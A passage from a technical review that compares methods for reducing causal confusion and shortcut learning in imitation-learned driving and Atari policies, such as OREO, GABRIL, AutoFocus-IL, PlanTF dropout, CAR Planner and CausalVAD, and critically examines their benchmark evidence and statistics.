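A model can also rely on the wrong part of a single image, such as a printed digit in a game or a traffic light that governs another lane. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing which parts of the image the network responds to. OREO hides whole objects at random during training, GABRIL steers the network towards where a person looked, and AutoFocus-IL uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects that matter. All three beat plain cloning in CARLA, by percentages at least as large as on Atari. But the driving models were weak, and the only driving test with an added misleading cue provides little evidence that the remedies worked by weakening a shortcut.

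### Hiding whole objects at random

Ordinary dropout blanks the cells of a network's feature map independently, so it seldom hides an object completely. Suppose the digit that shows the previous action covers four cells, and each disappears with probability 0.5. All four then disappear together in only one training pass out of 16. OREO, the method that *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes, makes them disappear together in half of the passes:

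1. An image-compression network (a VQ-VAE) learns a list of 512 codes and assigns the nearest code, q(t, i), to each cell i of image t. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code or similar ones.
2. For each code k, the method draws a number mₖ, which is 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 1. The mask Mₜ gives each cell the number drawn for its code.
3. Training minimises −log π(aₜ | f(sₜ) ⊙ Mₜ), where sₜ is the image, f the policy's image encoder and ⊙ multiplication cell by cell.

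OREO hides nothing from the policy during play. Over eight runs per game, it scored higher on average than behavioural cloning in 25 of 27 Atari games when the previous action was printed on the screen, and in 22 when it was not. The paper's scores imply a median gain across games of 20 per cent with the printed action and 12 per cent without it.

The unaltered games also contain shortcuts. In Pong, a cloned policy relied on the scoreboard, and covering the scoreboard during training produced a policy that played well whether the scoreboard was covered or visible. OREO did worse than cloning in the unaltered DemonAttack, scoring zero in every run, compared with 239 for cloning.

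For the driving test, the researchers trained on 150 demonstrations and ran four CARLA tasks of 25 routes each, in daytime weather and with no added cue. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over four runs:

| Task | Cloning | Ordinary dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 75.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| One turn | 43.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
| Navigation | 16.9 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0 | 26.0 | 30.0 |

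OREO raised the average success rate across the driving tasks from 38 to 56 per cent. But ordinary dropout, which ignores objects, achieved almost two thirds of that gain. On Atari with the printed cue, dropout achieved less than a fifth of OREO's gain in mean score. Much of the improvement in driving may therefore come simply from less overfitting to a small data set.

Random hiding also does not distinguish causes from shortcuts. When OREO hides a red light, the correct action in the training data is still "brake", so the policy has to learn to brake from whatever else is in view, such as stationary cars. The paper acknowledges that the method does not identify causal relationships.

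### Pulling the network towards a person's gaze

Eye movements might supply that missing information. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (2024), Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues recorded drivers' eye movements in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. They argue that a driver's gaze is easy to obtain and highly correlated with the causal elements of a scene.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, applied the idea to both games and driving. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA, with an eye tracker under the monitor. For each image i, they turned the gaze positions (x, y) into a soft mask:

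ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) I), for j from −k to k.

N is a bell-shaped spot of width γ centred on the gaze position. Because α and β are below 1, spots from earlier and later frames are fainter and wider. Later frames are included because people often look at an object shortly after it starts to matter. Rescaling ḡᵢ to lie between 0 and 1 gives the final mask gᵢ, and the training loss is

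L = L_BC + (λ / NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖².

L_BC is the usual cloning loss, and ψ(oᵢ) is the output of the network's last convolutional layer for image oᵢ. The function φ turns this output into a map of how strongly each part of the image activates the network. N is the number of images, M the number of values in each mask, and λ the weight of the gaze term. The policy uses gaze data only during training.

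With eight training seeds per game, GABRIL raised the score of the median Atari game by 21.5 per cent with the misleading printed cue and 8.8 per cent without it. A remedy that weakens the shortcut should help more when the cue is present. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues retested OREO on their human demonstrations, however, its median gain was smaller with the cue (7.0 per cent) than without it (9.9 per cent).

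The driving experiments used 10 of Bench2Drive's 44 kinds of traffic situation, chosen for their potential to cause causal confusion, with 20 demonstrations of each. They added no cue, trained one model per method, and left out OREO because it was slow to train. The test included 40 routes sampled from the training data, run with a new random seed, as well as unseen routes. GABRIL raised the driving score from 49.7 to 57.9 on the familiar routes, an increase of 17 per cent, and from 17.0 to 25.6 on the unseen ones. The "76%" in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain over cloning with the next best method's gain.

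### Replacing the eye tracker with a vision-language model

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model instead of gaze recordings. The model receives 25 frames from each demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector then finds and tracks those objects. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model receives the current frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that mattered for that action.

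A soft spot around each selected object, at position μ, produces the mask:

ḡₜ(p) = Σₖ αᵏ Σᵢ exp(−‖p − μᵢ,ₜ₋ₖ‖² / (2γ²β^(−2k))), for k from 0 to 4.

Here p is a pixel, and ḡₜ is again rescaled to give gₜ. In CARLA, where the images are 320 pixels wide, a spot from the current frame has a width γ of 15 pixels. A spot from four frames earlier is about 37 pixels wide and a quarter as strong. The loss penalises activation outside the mask:

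L = L_BC + λ ‖(1 − gₜ) ⊙ ψ²(oₜ)‖₂.

Gong and colleagues did not test the method on Atari. They trained on the CARLA demonstrations collected for GABRIL and ran every method on 10 familiar and 10 unseen routes, with two random seeds for each route. They also repeated the whole test with the previous action drawn along the top of every frame, using a red circle for braking and an arrow for steering and throttle. Neither of the other two papers had added a misleading cue to its driving test. These are Gong and colleagues' driving scores:

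| Method | Familiar routes | Familiar, with icons | Unseen routes | Unseen, with icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.8 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| GABRIL | 55.2 | 40.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | 49.8 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 44.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |

Each score averages 20 drives, so changing one drive from complete failure to a perfect score adds five points. GABRIL's 7.4-point lead over cloning on the familiar routes equals about one and a half such changes. The lead is reassuringly close to the 8.2 points that Banayeeanzade and colleagues had found. Other results were less stable. GABRIL combined with an older method, which uses gaze to guide dropout, scored 56.5 on familiar routes in the first paper and 42.3 in the second, where it scored below cloning. The same combination had been the best method on Atari.

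### Did the remedies make the icons less harmful?

If a remedy weakens reliance on the icons, adding them should lower the remedied model's score less than plain cloning's. On the familiar routes, the icons lowered plain cloning's score by 15.1 points (31 per cent of its original score), GABRIL's by 14.6 (26 per cent) and AutoFocus-IL's by 17.6 (28 per cent). AutoFocus-IL's two scores each have a standard error of almost four points, so these differences are too small to count as evidence that either remedy weakens reliance on the icons.

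On the unseen routes, both remedies lost a smaller share of their scores than cloning did: 11 per cent for AutoFocus-IL and only 1 per cent for GABRIL, against 28 per cent for cloning. But AutoFocus-IL and cloning both lost 3.4 points. Cloning's percentage was higher because it started with only 12.2 points.

Surprisingly, the icons hurt performance a lot on the familiar routes, even though they sit at the edge of the image, where the penalty should suppress them. This may be because each cell of the last convolutional layer can draw on a wide area of the image, so strong activation over a pedestrian could still carry information about an icon elsewhere. Changing the icons while keeping the road the same would show whether the model's actions depend on them, but the paper does not report such a test.

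Without the spots from earlier frames, AutoFocus-IL gained only 2 to 4 points over cloning (its second row in the table), so most of its benefit came from blurring the mask over time. Gong and colleagues suggest that the blurring makes up for objects the detector missed. Blurring also widens the mask, and a wider mask penalises less of the image, which might help wherever the spots are. Testing masks with the same spots in random places would separate these explanations, but neither gaze paper reports that control.

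### Large percentages from low scores

The relative gains over cloning are no smaller in driving than on Atari. For Atari, this table gives the gain in the median game. For driving, it gives the gain in the average success rate (OREO) or driving score, first on familiar routes and then on unseen ones.

| Remedy | Atari, cue added | Atari, unaltered | Driving, cue added | Driving, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
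| OREO | 20% | 12% | not tested | 46% |
| OREO, retested | 7% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| GABRIL | 22% | 9% | 24%, 123% | 15%, 63% |
| AutoFocus-IL | not tested | not tested | 36%, 203% | 30%, 147% |

GABRIL's driving figures come from the later test by Gong and colleagues, because its own paper had no version with an added cue. The largest percentage gains are all on unseen routes, where cloning scored 12 points or less. On unaltered routes, GABRIL gained between 7 and 8 points on both familiar and unseen routes, which is 15 per cent on the familiar ones and 63 per cent on the unseen ones.

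The abstract of *AutoFocus-IL* reports a 104 per cent improvement over cloning in CARLA. That figure matches the average of the method's four percentages in the table, but the average score rose by 61 per cent, from 25.4 to 41.0.

### Where gaze and causes come apart

GABRIL's theoretical argument rests on the assumption that

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)),

where s stands for the causes of the expert's decision and t and t′ for two settings of everything else. In words, changing something irrelevant must not change where the expert looks. A bright new billboard violates this if the driver glances at it but drives on as before. The loss then pulls the network's activation towards the billboard. A very brief glance leaves only a faint trace in the mask, but a driver who reads the advertisement leaves a strong one.

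Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that irrelevant things can distract even experts. They told the participants to look only at the monitor and discarded recordings in which someone was distracted. These precautions make the assumption more plausible for their data than for recordings from ordinary traffic.

Peripheral vision causes the opposite error. A driver watching a pedestrian on the left can notice a car drifting in from the right without looking at it. In GABRIL's driving data, the spots are 30 pixels wide, so a car 100 pixels from a steady gaze has a mask value below 0.01. The loss treats the car almost like empty sky, although it may be the reason the driver brakes. Gong and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that gaze often rests on a single point.

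Their own method has a similar gap. The vision-language model runs once on a set of objects and does not run again until the set changes. A pedestrian left out of the mask while on the pavement can therefore step into the road and still be left out. The objects the model selects are also only plausible explanations of the expert's action, since nobody removed an object to test whether the expert would have acted differently.

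A model that attends to the right part of the image can still learn some shortcuts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Masking the image also cannot correct a model's misuse of a speed reading, because the reading is not in the image.

The project page for *GABRIL* shows activation maps from two models turning left. The cloned model responds to the traffic lights of the crossing road, which the page calls a clear sign of causal confusion, while GABRIL's model responds to the oncoming cars and the light ahead. But GABRIL's loss directly trains the activation map to resemble human gaze, so a sensible map is weak evidence that the model's driving decisions depend on the right objects. A better test would be to change the colour of the crossing road's lights and see whether the driving changes.

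### Compared with the strong models of the time

AutoFocus-IL (2025) scored 62.4 on routes it had trained on and 30.2 on unseen ones. Both are well below SimLingo's 85.94, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives as a leading driving score on Bench2Drive. The score on unseen routes is also below the 40.70 that *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) lists for TCP, an older planner. The comparison is rough, because SimLingo and TCP drove all 220 routes and AutoFocus-IL learned from just 71 minutes of driving. Still, a network that fails most unfamiliar routes has many faults that better use of the image could correct, whether or not they involve a shortcut.

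OREO's driving model was also weak. It completed 36 per cent of navigation routes. Two years earlier, Codevilla and colleagues' model had completed about 90 per cent of its attempts on empty roads in NoCrash, a different CARLA benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that guiding attention also helps a stronger driving model. *Guiding Attention in End to End Driving Models* (2024) adds an attention loss to CIL++, a camera-based model trained on 55 hours of driving. In an unseen town with new weather, the driving score rose from 36.5 to 58.2. The success rate hardly changed (70.0 and 73.3 per cent, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 5.8), so the improvement came mainly from fewer or less serious infractions. These scores alone do not show whether the model stopped using a shortcut or just perceived the road better.

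*FocusDrive* (2026) has since applied the approach to NAVSIM, labelling where the planner should look in 13.1 per cent of the training scenes. A higher NAVSIM score alone would not show that the labels made the planner respond better to traffic.

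## Do shortcut remedies help planners tested on recorded city traffic?

On nuPlan, the benchmark built on recorded city driving, two remedies raised the same planner's score. In difficult scenes with traffic that reacts, it scored 53.11 without a remedy, 59.83 when training randomly hid some of the car's own readings, and 66.12 when training limited how much the planner could concentrate on a few of them. A rule-based planner still scored higher, at 75.19, and there is little evidence that the remedies' gains came from weakening a shortcut.

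### What the car's own readings cost

The planner, PlanTF, comes from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and was trained on a million frames of human driving. It receives the tracked positions of other road users over the past two seconds, a detailed map with traffic lights and speed limits, and the route, but no camera images. It also receives six numbers, or channels, about the car: its position (x and y), heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. A transformer, a network in which each input can draw on all the others, turns these inputs into a path for the next eight seconds. A standard controller then steers the car along the path, and no rules correct the path.

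Cheng and colleagues tested the planner on two sets of 280 scenarios, a random split and a hard split, each with 20 scenarios from each of 14 types. For the hard split, they ran PDM-Closed, Dauner and colleagues' rule-based planner, on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 in which it did worst.

They first varied what the planner knew about its own motion. The closed-loop scores here are for traffic that reacts:

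| Information about the car | Open loop, random split | Closed loop, random split | Closed loop, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past two seconds of motion | 90.28 | 59.85 | 49.34 |
| Position and heading now | 81.13 | 79.38 | 63.14 |
| The same, and speed | 86.42 | 75.75 | 62.51 |
| The same, and acceleration | 87.71 | 74.51 | 54.91 |
| The same, and steering angle | 88.45 | 77.52 | 55.99 |

As in other tests of copying, the planner given the car's history predicted best but drove worst. More surprisingly, the planner given only the car's current position and heading drove best. Those inputs carry almost no information, because all coordinates are measured from the car itself. This planner has to estimate the car's speed, presumably from the road and the traffic, which explains its poor open-loop score.

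Cheng and colleagues also changed the steering angle reading in a left-turn scene from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, leaving everything else the same. The six-channel planner's path then ran off the road. This is good evidence that the planner relies on the steering reading, but it comes from only one scene.

### Hiding readings at random

Their remedy, the state dropout encoder, applies the idea behind ChauffeurNet's dropout to the car's current readings. It turns each reading into a token, and a small attention module combines the six tokens into a summary of the car's state. During training, it randomly drops the tokens for speed, acceleration and steering, but never those for position and heading. At test time, the planner receives all six.

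The final version drops each reading's token with probability 0.75. If the draws are independent, all three readings are missing in 42 per cent of training examples and all three are present in 1.6 per cent. The planner therefore has to learn to drive mostly from the map and the traffic, but it can use the readings when it has them.

With reacting traffic, dropout raised the score from 74.79 to 80.59 on the random split and from 58.99 to 61.70 on the hard one. The open-loop score fell slightly on both, so someone relying on open-loop tests would have rejected the remedy. Dropout did better than deleting the readings on the random split but slightly worse on the hard one, where the planner with only position and heading scored 63.14.

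Dropout also seems to have allowed a second remedy to work. Cheng and colleagues displaced the car slightly during training, recentred the scene on it, and kept the human's path as the target, which teaches the planner to recover from small errors. This raised the reactive score of the six-channel planner with dropout from 74.10 to 80.59, but the score of a five-channel planner without dropout barely changed, from 74.50 to 74.51. They suspect that practice at recovering didn't help the second planner because its main problem was extrapolating from its own motion.

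### Changing the traffic in PLUTO

A planner can also use other vehicles' behavior as a shortcut. For example, it may slow down because nearby cars are slowing down, without responding to a red light. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) kept the state dropout and added training on altered copies of each scene.

Slightly disturbing the car's own state or removing vehicles that don't interact with it leaves the human driver's path valid. Four other changes can make the path wrong: removing the vehicles ahead, inserting a vehicle in the car's way, removing the vehicles it interacts with, or switching a traffic light between red and green.

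The network compresses the original scene, a copy with a valid path and a copy with an invalid one into the codes z, z⁺ and z⁻. A contrastive loss then pulls the first two together and pushes the third away:

L = log(1 + exp((s⁻ − s⁺)/σ)).

s⁺ and s⁻ are the cosine similarities of z to z⁺ and z⁻, and σ is 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. If both copies have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, the loss is 0.69. If the invalid copy's similarity falls to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.31, and if it falls to 0.4, the loss is below 0.01.

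The invalid copies have no correct path because nobody recorded what a driver would have done in them. The contrastive loss can therefore teach the network only to represent a red light differently from a green one. The planner still has to learn from the ordinary recordings to stop at a red light.

Cheng and colleagues added PLUTO's components one at a time and tested each version on 280 scenarios with replayed traffic. State dropout raised the score from 87.04 to 89.64. Contrastive training, added later, raised it from 90.69 to 91.66. Progress and comfort improved, but the collision subscore hardly changed (97.57 to 97.59) and the time-to-collision subscore fell slightly. One would expect fewer collisions if contrastive training had taught the planner to respond to the right vehicles. The contrastive version also took 45 hours to train instead of 22, and there was no control with the same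 extra computation.

### A limit on attention

Kim and Choi (2026), in *CAR Planner*, object that dropout discards information and affects the planner's use of its readings only indirectly. They keep all six channels during training and restrict the attention weights instead. These are six non-negative numbers a₁ to a₆ that add up to 1 and set how much each channel's token contributes to the summary of the car's state. Kim and Choi measure concentration as the average distance from equal weights,

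d(a) = (1/6) Σᵢ |aᵢ − 1/6|,

and require D, the average of d over a training batch, to stay at or below 0.12.

The value of d is 0 when all channels have equal weight and 0.278 when one channel has all the weight. The limit on d is fairly loose. It allows a planner to put half its attention on speed and a tenth on each of the other channels, which gives d = 0.111. Weights of 0.4 on two channels and 0.05 on the other four give d = 0.156, which exceeds the limit. Individual scenes can exceed the limit as long as the batch average does not.

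To enforce it, *CAR Planner* uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which makes a violation more expensive the longer it lasts. With g = D − 0.12, and [g]₊ equal to g when g is positive and otherwise 0, training minimises

L_task + λ[g]₊ + (ρ/2)[g]₊²,

where L_task is the ordinary imitation loss and ρ is 3. After each training step, the multiplier λ is updated:

λ ← max{0, λ + ρ[g]₊}.

If D stayed at 0.156, λ would grow by about 0.11 per step until the weights spread out. In the usual form of the method, λ falls again when the planner meets the limit with some margin. Here λ cannot fall, because [g]₊ is never negative, but the penalty is still zero whenever the planner meets the limit.

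The constraint may work by weakening the influence of speed, acceleration and steering rather than by balancing useful cues. Because the coordinates are centred on the car, its position and heading should be the same in every scene. Moving attention towards these three channels would therefore have much the same effect as deleting the others. Kim and Choi did not include the natural control, a planner with only position and heading.

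### One backbone, three results

The next table compares the versions on the hard split, with one column for the random split. The first three versions share an architecture and differ only in the remedy. PLUTO has a different architecture and is shown without the rule-based step that normally selects its final path.

| Planner | Open loop, hard | Replayed traffic, hard | Reacting traffic, hard | Reacting traffic, random |
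|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82.48 | 65.30 | 53.11 | 74.48 |
| State dropout | 83.34 | 70.03 | 59.83 | 79.36 |
| Attention constraint | 86.31 | 70.81 | 66.12 | 78.31 |
| PLUTO | 81.89 | 70.28 | 56.70 | 77.96 |
| PDM-Closed | 26.43 | 65.08 | 75.19 | 91.64 |

Dropout improved the score on the hard split with reacting traffic by 6.72 points, but the open-loop score by only 0.86. The constraint outperformed dropout mainly on the hard split with reacting traffic. Its lead was 0.78 points with replayed traffic, and dropout scored higher on the random split with reacting traffic. If the constraint mainly corrected how the planner used its own readings, one might expect a clearer benefit with replayed traffic too.

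In hard scenes with reacting traffic, dropout changed the kind of mistake the planner made. The progress subscore rose from 72.79 to 84.55, as one would expect if the car had been standing still too often without dropout. But the collision subscore fell from 88.11 to 85.84, meaning more collisions. History dropout had produced the same trade-off in CARLA. The constraint improved both subscores, to 87.13 for progress and 91.83 for collisions.

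PDM-Closed remains 9 points ahead of the best of these learned planners on the hard split, even though that split consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed does worst. It follows the centre of the lane and chooses among several settings of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow the same formula, which may give PDM-Closed an advantage. In replayed traffic, all four learned planners match or beat it.

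Rules also account for much of PLUTO's best-known result. On Val14, a larger nuPlan test set, PLUTO with its rule-based selection step scored 93.21 in replayed traffic, just above PDM-Closed's 93.08. When the traffic could react, PLUTO scored 92.06 with the step and 80.01 without it, while PDM-Closed scored 93.20.

### Did the scores rise because reliance fell?

Kim and Choi say that the planner's attention collapses onto a few channels and that this drives the shortcut learning. To test their remedy, they compared each version's score with six channels and with five. They interpret a smaller difference as less reliance on shortcuts. These are the results with reacting traffic:

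| Version | Random, six | Random, five | Loss | Hard, six | Hard, five | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.48 | 73.67 | 0.81 | 53.11 | 49.87 | 3.24 |
| State dropout | 79.36 | 72.72 | 6.64 | 59.83 | 56.91 | 2.92 |
| Attention constraint | 78.31 | 78.01 | 0.30 | 66.12 | 64.26 | 1.86 |

On the random split, dropout raised the six-channel score by almost 5 points, and the loss from removing a channel grew eightfold. By Kim and Choi's measure, the planner drove better while depending more on that channel. With five channels, dropout did not help on this split.

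The constraint has the smallest losses in the table, but they do not explain its gain either. On the hard split, the constrained planner beat the version without a remedy by 13.01 points with six channels and by 14.39 with five. The benefit was about as large, and perhaps slightly larger, after the channel was removed, so it cannot have come from relying on that channel less. In hard scenes with replayed traffic, removing the channel hurt the constrained planner the most, lowering its score by 2.19 points, compared with 1.40 without a remedy and 0.76 with dropout.

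*CAR Planner* does not say whether Kim and Choi trained a new planner with five channels or removed one channel from a finished planner, and the meaning of the losses depends on which they did. If they trained a new one, a loss means that the channel helps the planner drive. Removing a harmful shortcut should instead raise the score, as removing the two seconds of history did in the original PlanTF experiments. If they removed the channel at test time, a loss of 6.64 points would be hard to explain, because dropout should have prepared the planner well by making it practise without each reading in much of its training.

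The original PlanTF tables allow the same calculation for the steering angle, using separately trained planners. On the random split, adding the steering angle raised the score by 0.28 points without dropout and 4.84 with it. On the hard split, it raised the score by 4.08 points without dropout and lowered it by 0.18 with it. This reversal casts doubt on explanations of the random-split result, such as dropout helping the planner make good use of steering in ordinary scenes.

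Kim and Choi also show two hard scenes in which the dropout planner's attention concentrates on a few channels, notably acceleration, before it fails. Attention weights are poor evidence of reliance, because the summary of the car's state is a weighted sum of tokens. A channel with a weight of 0.1 can contribute as much as one with a weight of 0.5 if its token values are five times as large. As with GABRIL's activation maps, the training also shapes the weights directly, so a more even spread of attention is little evidence of more even reliance. Neither scene includes a test that changes only the acceleration reading.

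### How much could be chance?

In a set of 280 scenarios, raising one scenario from complete failure to a perfect score adds 0.36 points to the average. Dropout's gain on the hard split is therefore equivalent to about 19 scenarios improving this much, and the constraint's gain to about 36. The losses of 0.30 and 0.81 points from removing a channel are equivalent to one or two scenarios dropping from a perfect score to complete failure.

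Kim and Choi report no repeated training runs. Two of the PlanTF tables happen to include the six-channel planner without dropout, with hard reactive scores of 55.99 and 58.99, which gives some indication of the variation between runs. If this difference is due to chance in training, the standard deviation is roughly 2 points for a single run and about 3 points for the difference between two runs. The constraint's 13-point gain is then well beyond chance, but its 6-point lead over dropout is only about two standard deviations. The surprising growth in dropout's loss could be due to chance, because it combines the variation in four scores.

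Dropout's gain on the hard split also depends on the baseline. Kim and Choi's own version without a remedy scored 53.11, lower than either of the original results, so the gain ranges from 2.7 to 6.7 points. Parts of the system unrelated to shortcuts can have effects of this size. For example, *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that replacing only the controller that follows the planned path raised one planner's Val14 score by 4.07 points.

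The evidence for the constraint comes from one group. The full manuscript names no authors, and the group's website lists it as submitted to a robotics journal. A Korean automotive engineering conference accepted an earlier version, *CAR Planner* (Kim and Choi, 2025). Kim's thesis, *Robust Imitation Learning with Attention Constraints and Risk Awareness for Motion Planning* (2026), also reports better robustness on nuPlan, but it combines the constraint with a second method for handling risk.

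### Dropout in other planners

Dropout has better independent support. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a planner that generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. With speed, acceleration and rate of turn as inputs, the planner scored 78.65 in nuPlan's closed loop. State dropout raised this to 82.90, but the cruder remedy of deleting these inputs raised it to 89.19, so dropout achieved only about 40 per cent of that gain. In *UniPlanner* (2025), a different remedy that suppresses features during training added 1.08 points on the random split with replayed traffic and 0.45 with reacting traffic.

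All these tests start from ordinary recordings, in which the car's initial motion largely determines what it should do next. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* argues that such tests cannot isolate copying. Its benchmark keeps the first second of a recording from Waymo's data and adds new goals, such as a turn where the human went straight. An imitation planner that always followed whichever of its predicted paths was nearest the goal reached 31 per cent of the goals. Combining it with reinforcement learning raised this to 50 per cent, but collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent and the rate of leaving the road rose from 9 to 27 per cent. The paper doesn't test dropout or the attention constraint, though its benchmark would be useful for testing both.

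Although deleting speed has helped some planners, speed can be useful to a planner trained differently. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network by letting it drive in simulation, where it experienced the results of its own actions, and rewarding it for staying close to the human's path. The car's own readings improved this planner's driving but made planners trained by open-loop imitation drive worse. Hiding the readings may therefore correct a fault of cloning while removing information the car needs.

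## Do causal remedies improve planners that drive from cameras?

Several camera-driven planners built on causal ideas score higher on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive than the models they extend, but nobody has shown that the gains come from relying less on a shortcut. CausalVAD, which tries to subtract the influence of driving context from a planner's features, raised the driving score on Bench2Drive by 7 points and finished about 12 more of the 220 routes. But when the speed reading was set to zero, it lost about as many points as the original model did. A method that changes the path the planner learns to follow and penalises predicted collisions raised the score much more, by 36 points.

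### Backdoor adjustment with two contexts

Backdoor adjustment estimates the effect of one thing on another when a common cause, called a confounder, influences both. In an example from *CausalVAD*, the cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, so a planner can learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react too weakly to a car that brakes elsewhere.

The numbers in this table are invented. Of 1,000 recorded frames, 200 show a junction and 800 show open road.

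| Context | Brake lights ahead | Frames | Expert brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | on | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| Junction | off | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Open road | on | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Open road | off | 760 | 76 (10%) |

Across both contexts, the expert brakes in 164 of the 200 frames with brake lights ahead (82 per cent) and in 100 of the 800 without them (12.5 per cent), a difference of 69.5 percentage points. This difference exaggerates the effect of the lights, because most of the frames with brake lights come from junctions, where the expert often brakes anyway.

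Backdoor adjustment calculates the braking rate separately for each context z, then averages the rates according to how common each context is overall:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Here S is the state of the brake lights, Y is the expert's braking, and Z is the context. The result is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58 with the lights on and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20 with them off. The lights therefore raise the probability of braking by 38 percentage points, a little over half of the apparent effect.

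The calculation works only if Z is recorded and accounts for all the confounding, and if the data contain every combination of lights and context. Even then, a planner that used the result and braked for 58 per cent of brake lights everywhere would brake too rarely at junctions, where the expert brakes for 90 per cent, and too often on open road, where the expert brakes for 50 per cent. A planner that can see the junction should use the figure for junctions. Spencer and colleagues make a similar objection, that ordinary cloning would recover the expert's behaviour if the learner observed everything relevant and had enough data.

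### How CausalVAD subtracts the context

A driving data set has no column for "context", so CausalVAD has to construct one. It extends VAD, an established planner that converts camera images into an overhead feature map. VAD then describes each object, map element and moving road user with a vector, or list of numbers. CausalVAD adds these steps:

1. A trained VAD model processes the whole training set once, and the researchers collect its vectors.
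2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 10 groups for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for moving road users. The centre of each group becomes a "prototype" that is meant to represent a typical driving context.
3. The researchers train a new network from scratch and keep the prototypes fixed. For each vector S, an attention module estimates the part C that the prototypes can predict.
4. A learned gate G, with values between 0 and 1, decides how much of that part to remove: S_clean = S − G ⊙ C.

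For example, if one number in the vector is 3, its estimated context part is 1 and the gate is 0.5, the planner receives 2.5. Before planning, the network uses the map prototypes to correct the vectors for road users, and the road-user prototypes to correct the vectors for map elements. In the braking example, this should remove the part of "the car ahead is braking" that is predictable from the junction. A second module makes a similar correction to the scores that classify objects and map elements.

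The supplement to *CausalVAD* assumes that a feature is the sum of a causal part and a context part. Backdoor adjustment would then replace each scene's context part with the average over all contexts. The supplement derives this expression but then also subtracts the average. It gives the same expression for what an ordinary model learns, which would mean that the ordinary model needed no correction. The mistaken subtraction may not matter in practice, because the average is the same for every scene and later layers could restore it. The supplement describes the method as an approximation and does not claim to prove that it identifies causes.

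### Can cluster centres stand in for an unobserved confounder?

Clusters can remove the bias only as far as they capture the true context, and small errors matter a lot. Suppose the clusters in the braking example put a random 10 per cent of the frames in the wrong context. Adjusting for them would reduce the apparent effect of the brake lights from 69.5 points to 55. The true effect is 38, so the adjustment would remove slightly less than half of the bias.

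The clusters also may not represent contexts, because clustering groups vectors that are similar for any reason. The researchers chose 10 object prototypes because nuScenes has 10 object categories, and they expected each prototype to capture the main misleading context for one category. But a cluster could just as well represent what pedestrians look like, and subtracting its centre would then remove useful information. This does not seem to have done serious harm, since object detection improved from 27.4 to 30.5 on its usual accuracy measure.

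A more basic problem is that CausalVAD trains with the same loss as VAD, and that loss contains no signal about which part of a feature is misleading. If a junction helps to predict the expert's braking in the recordings, removing that information makes the predictions worse, so training favors a closed gate. *CausalVAD* argues that fixing the prototypes forces the network to move its features away from them. But the attention module and the gate can still learn any correction that reduces the prediction error, including corrections that have nothing to do with confounding.

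Varying the clustering made little difference. Roughly halving the number of prototypes raised the average nuScenes error from 0.54 to 0.58 metres, and roughly doubling it gave 0.56. Two other clustering algorithms gave 0.53 and 0.54. A more informative control would use random vectors as prototypes. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from the extra layers, not from anything the clusters represent.

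### About twelve more routes

These are the results for CausalVAD and VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which it is built:

| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, average error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes, collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| NAVSIM, PDMS | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 14.18% | 19.42% |

The two planners share a backbone, and CausalVAD has only 4 per cent more parameters. On nuScenes, the classification module alone reduced the error to 0.63 metres, and the module that cleans the vectors reduced it to 0.57. The error fell by 36 per cent in turns (from 1.07 to 0.69 metres) and by 27 per cent elsewhere. Most nuScenes scenes are straight driving, so the larger improvement in turns would be expected if the method had weakened a habit of going straight. Better perception could have had the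 same effect, though, and both tests are open-loop.

The gain in closed loop is less certain. An increase of 5.24 percentage points corresponds to about 11.5 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. If every route is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1418 × 0.8582/220 + 0.1942 × 0.8058/220) = 0.036,

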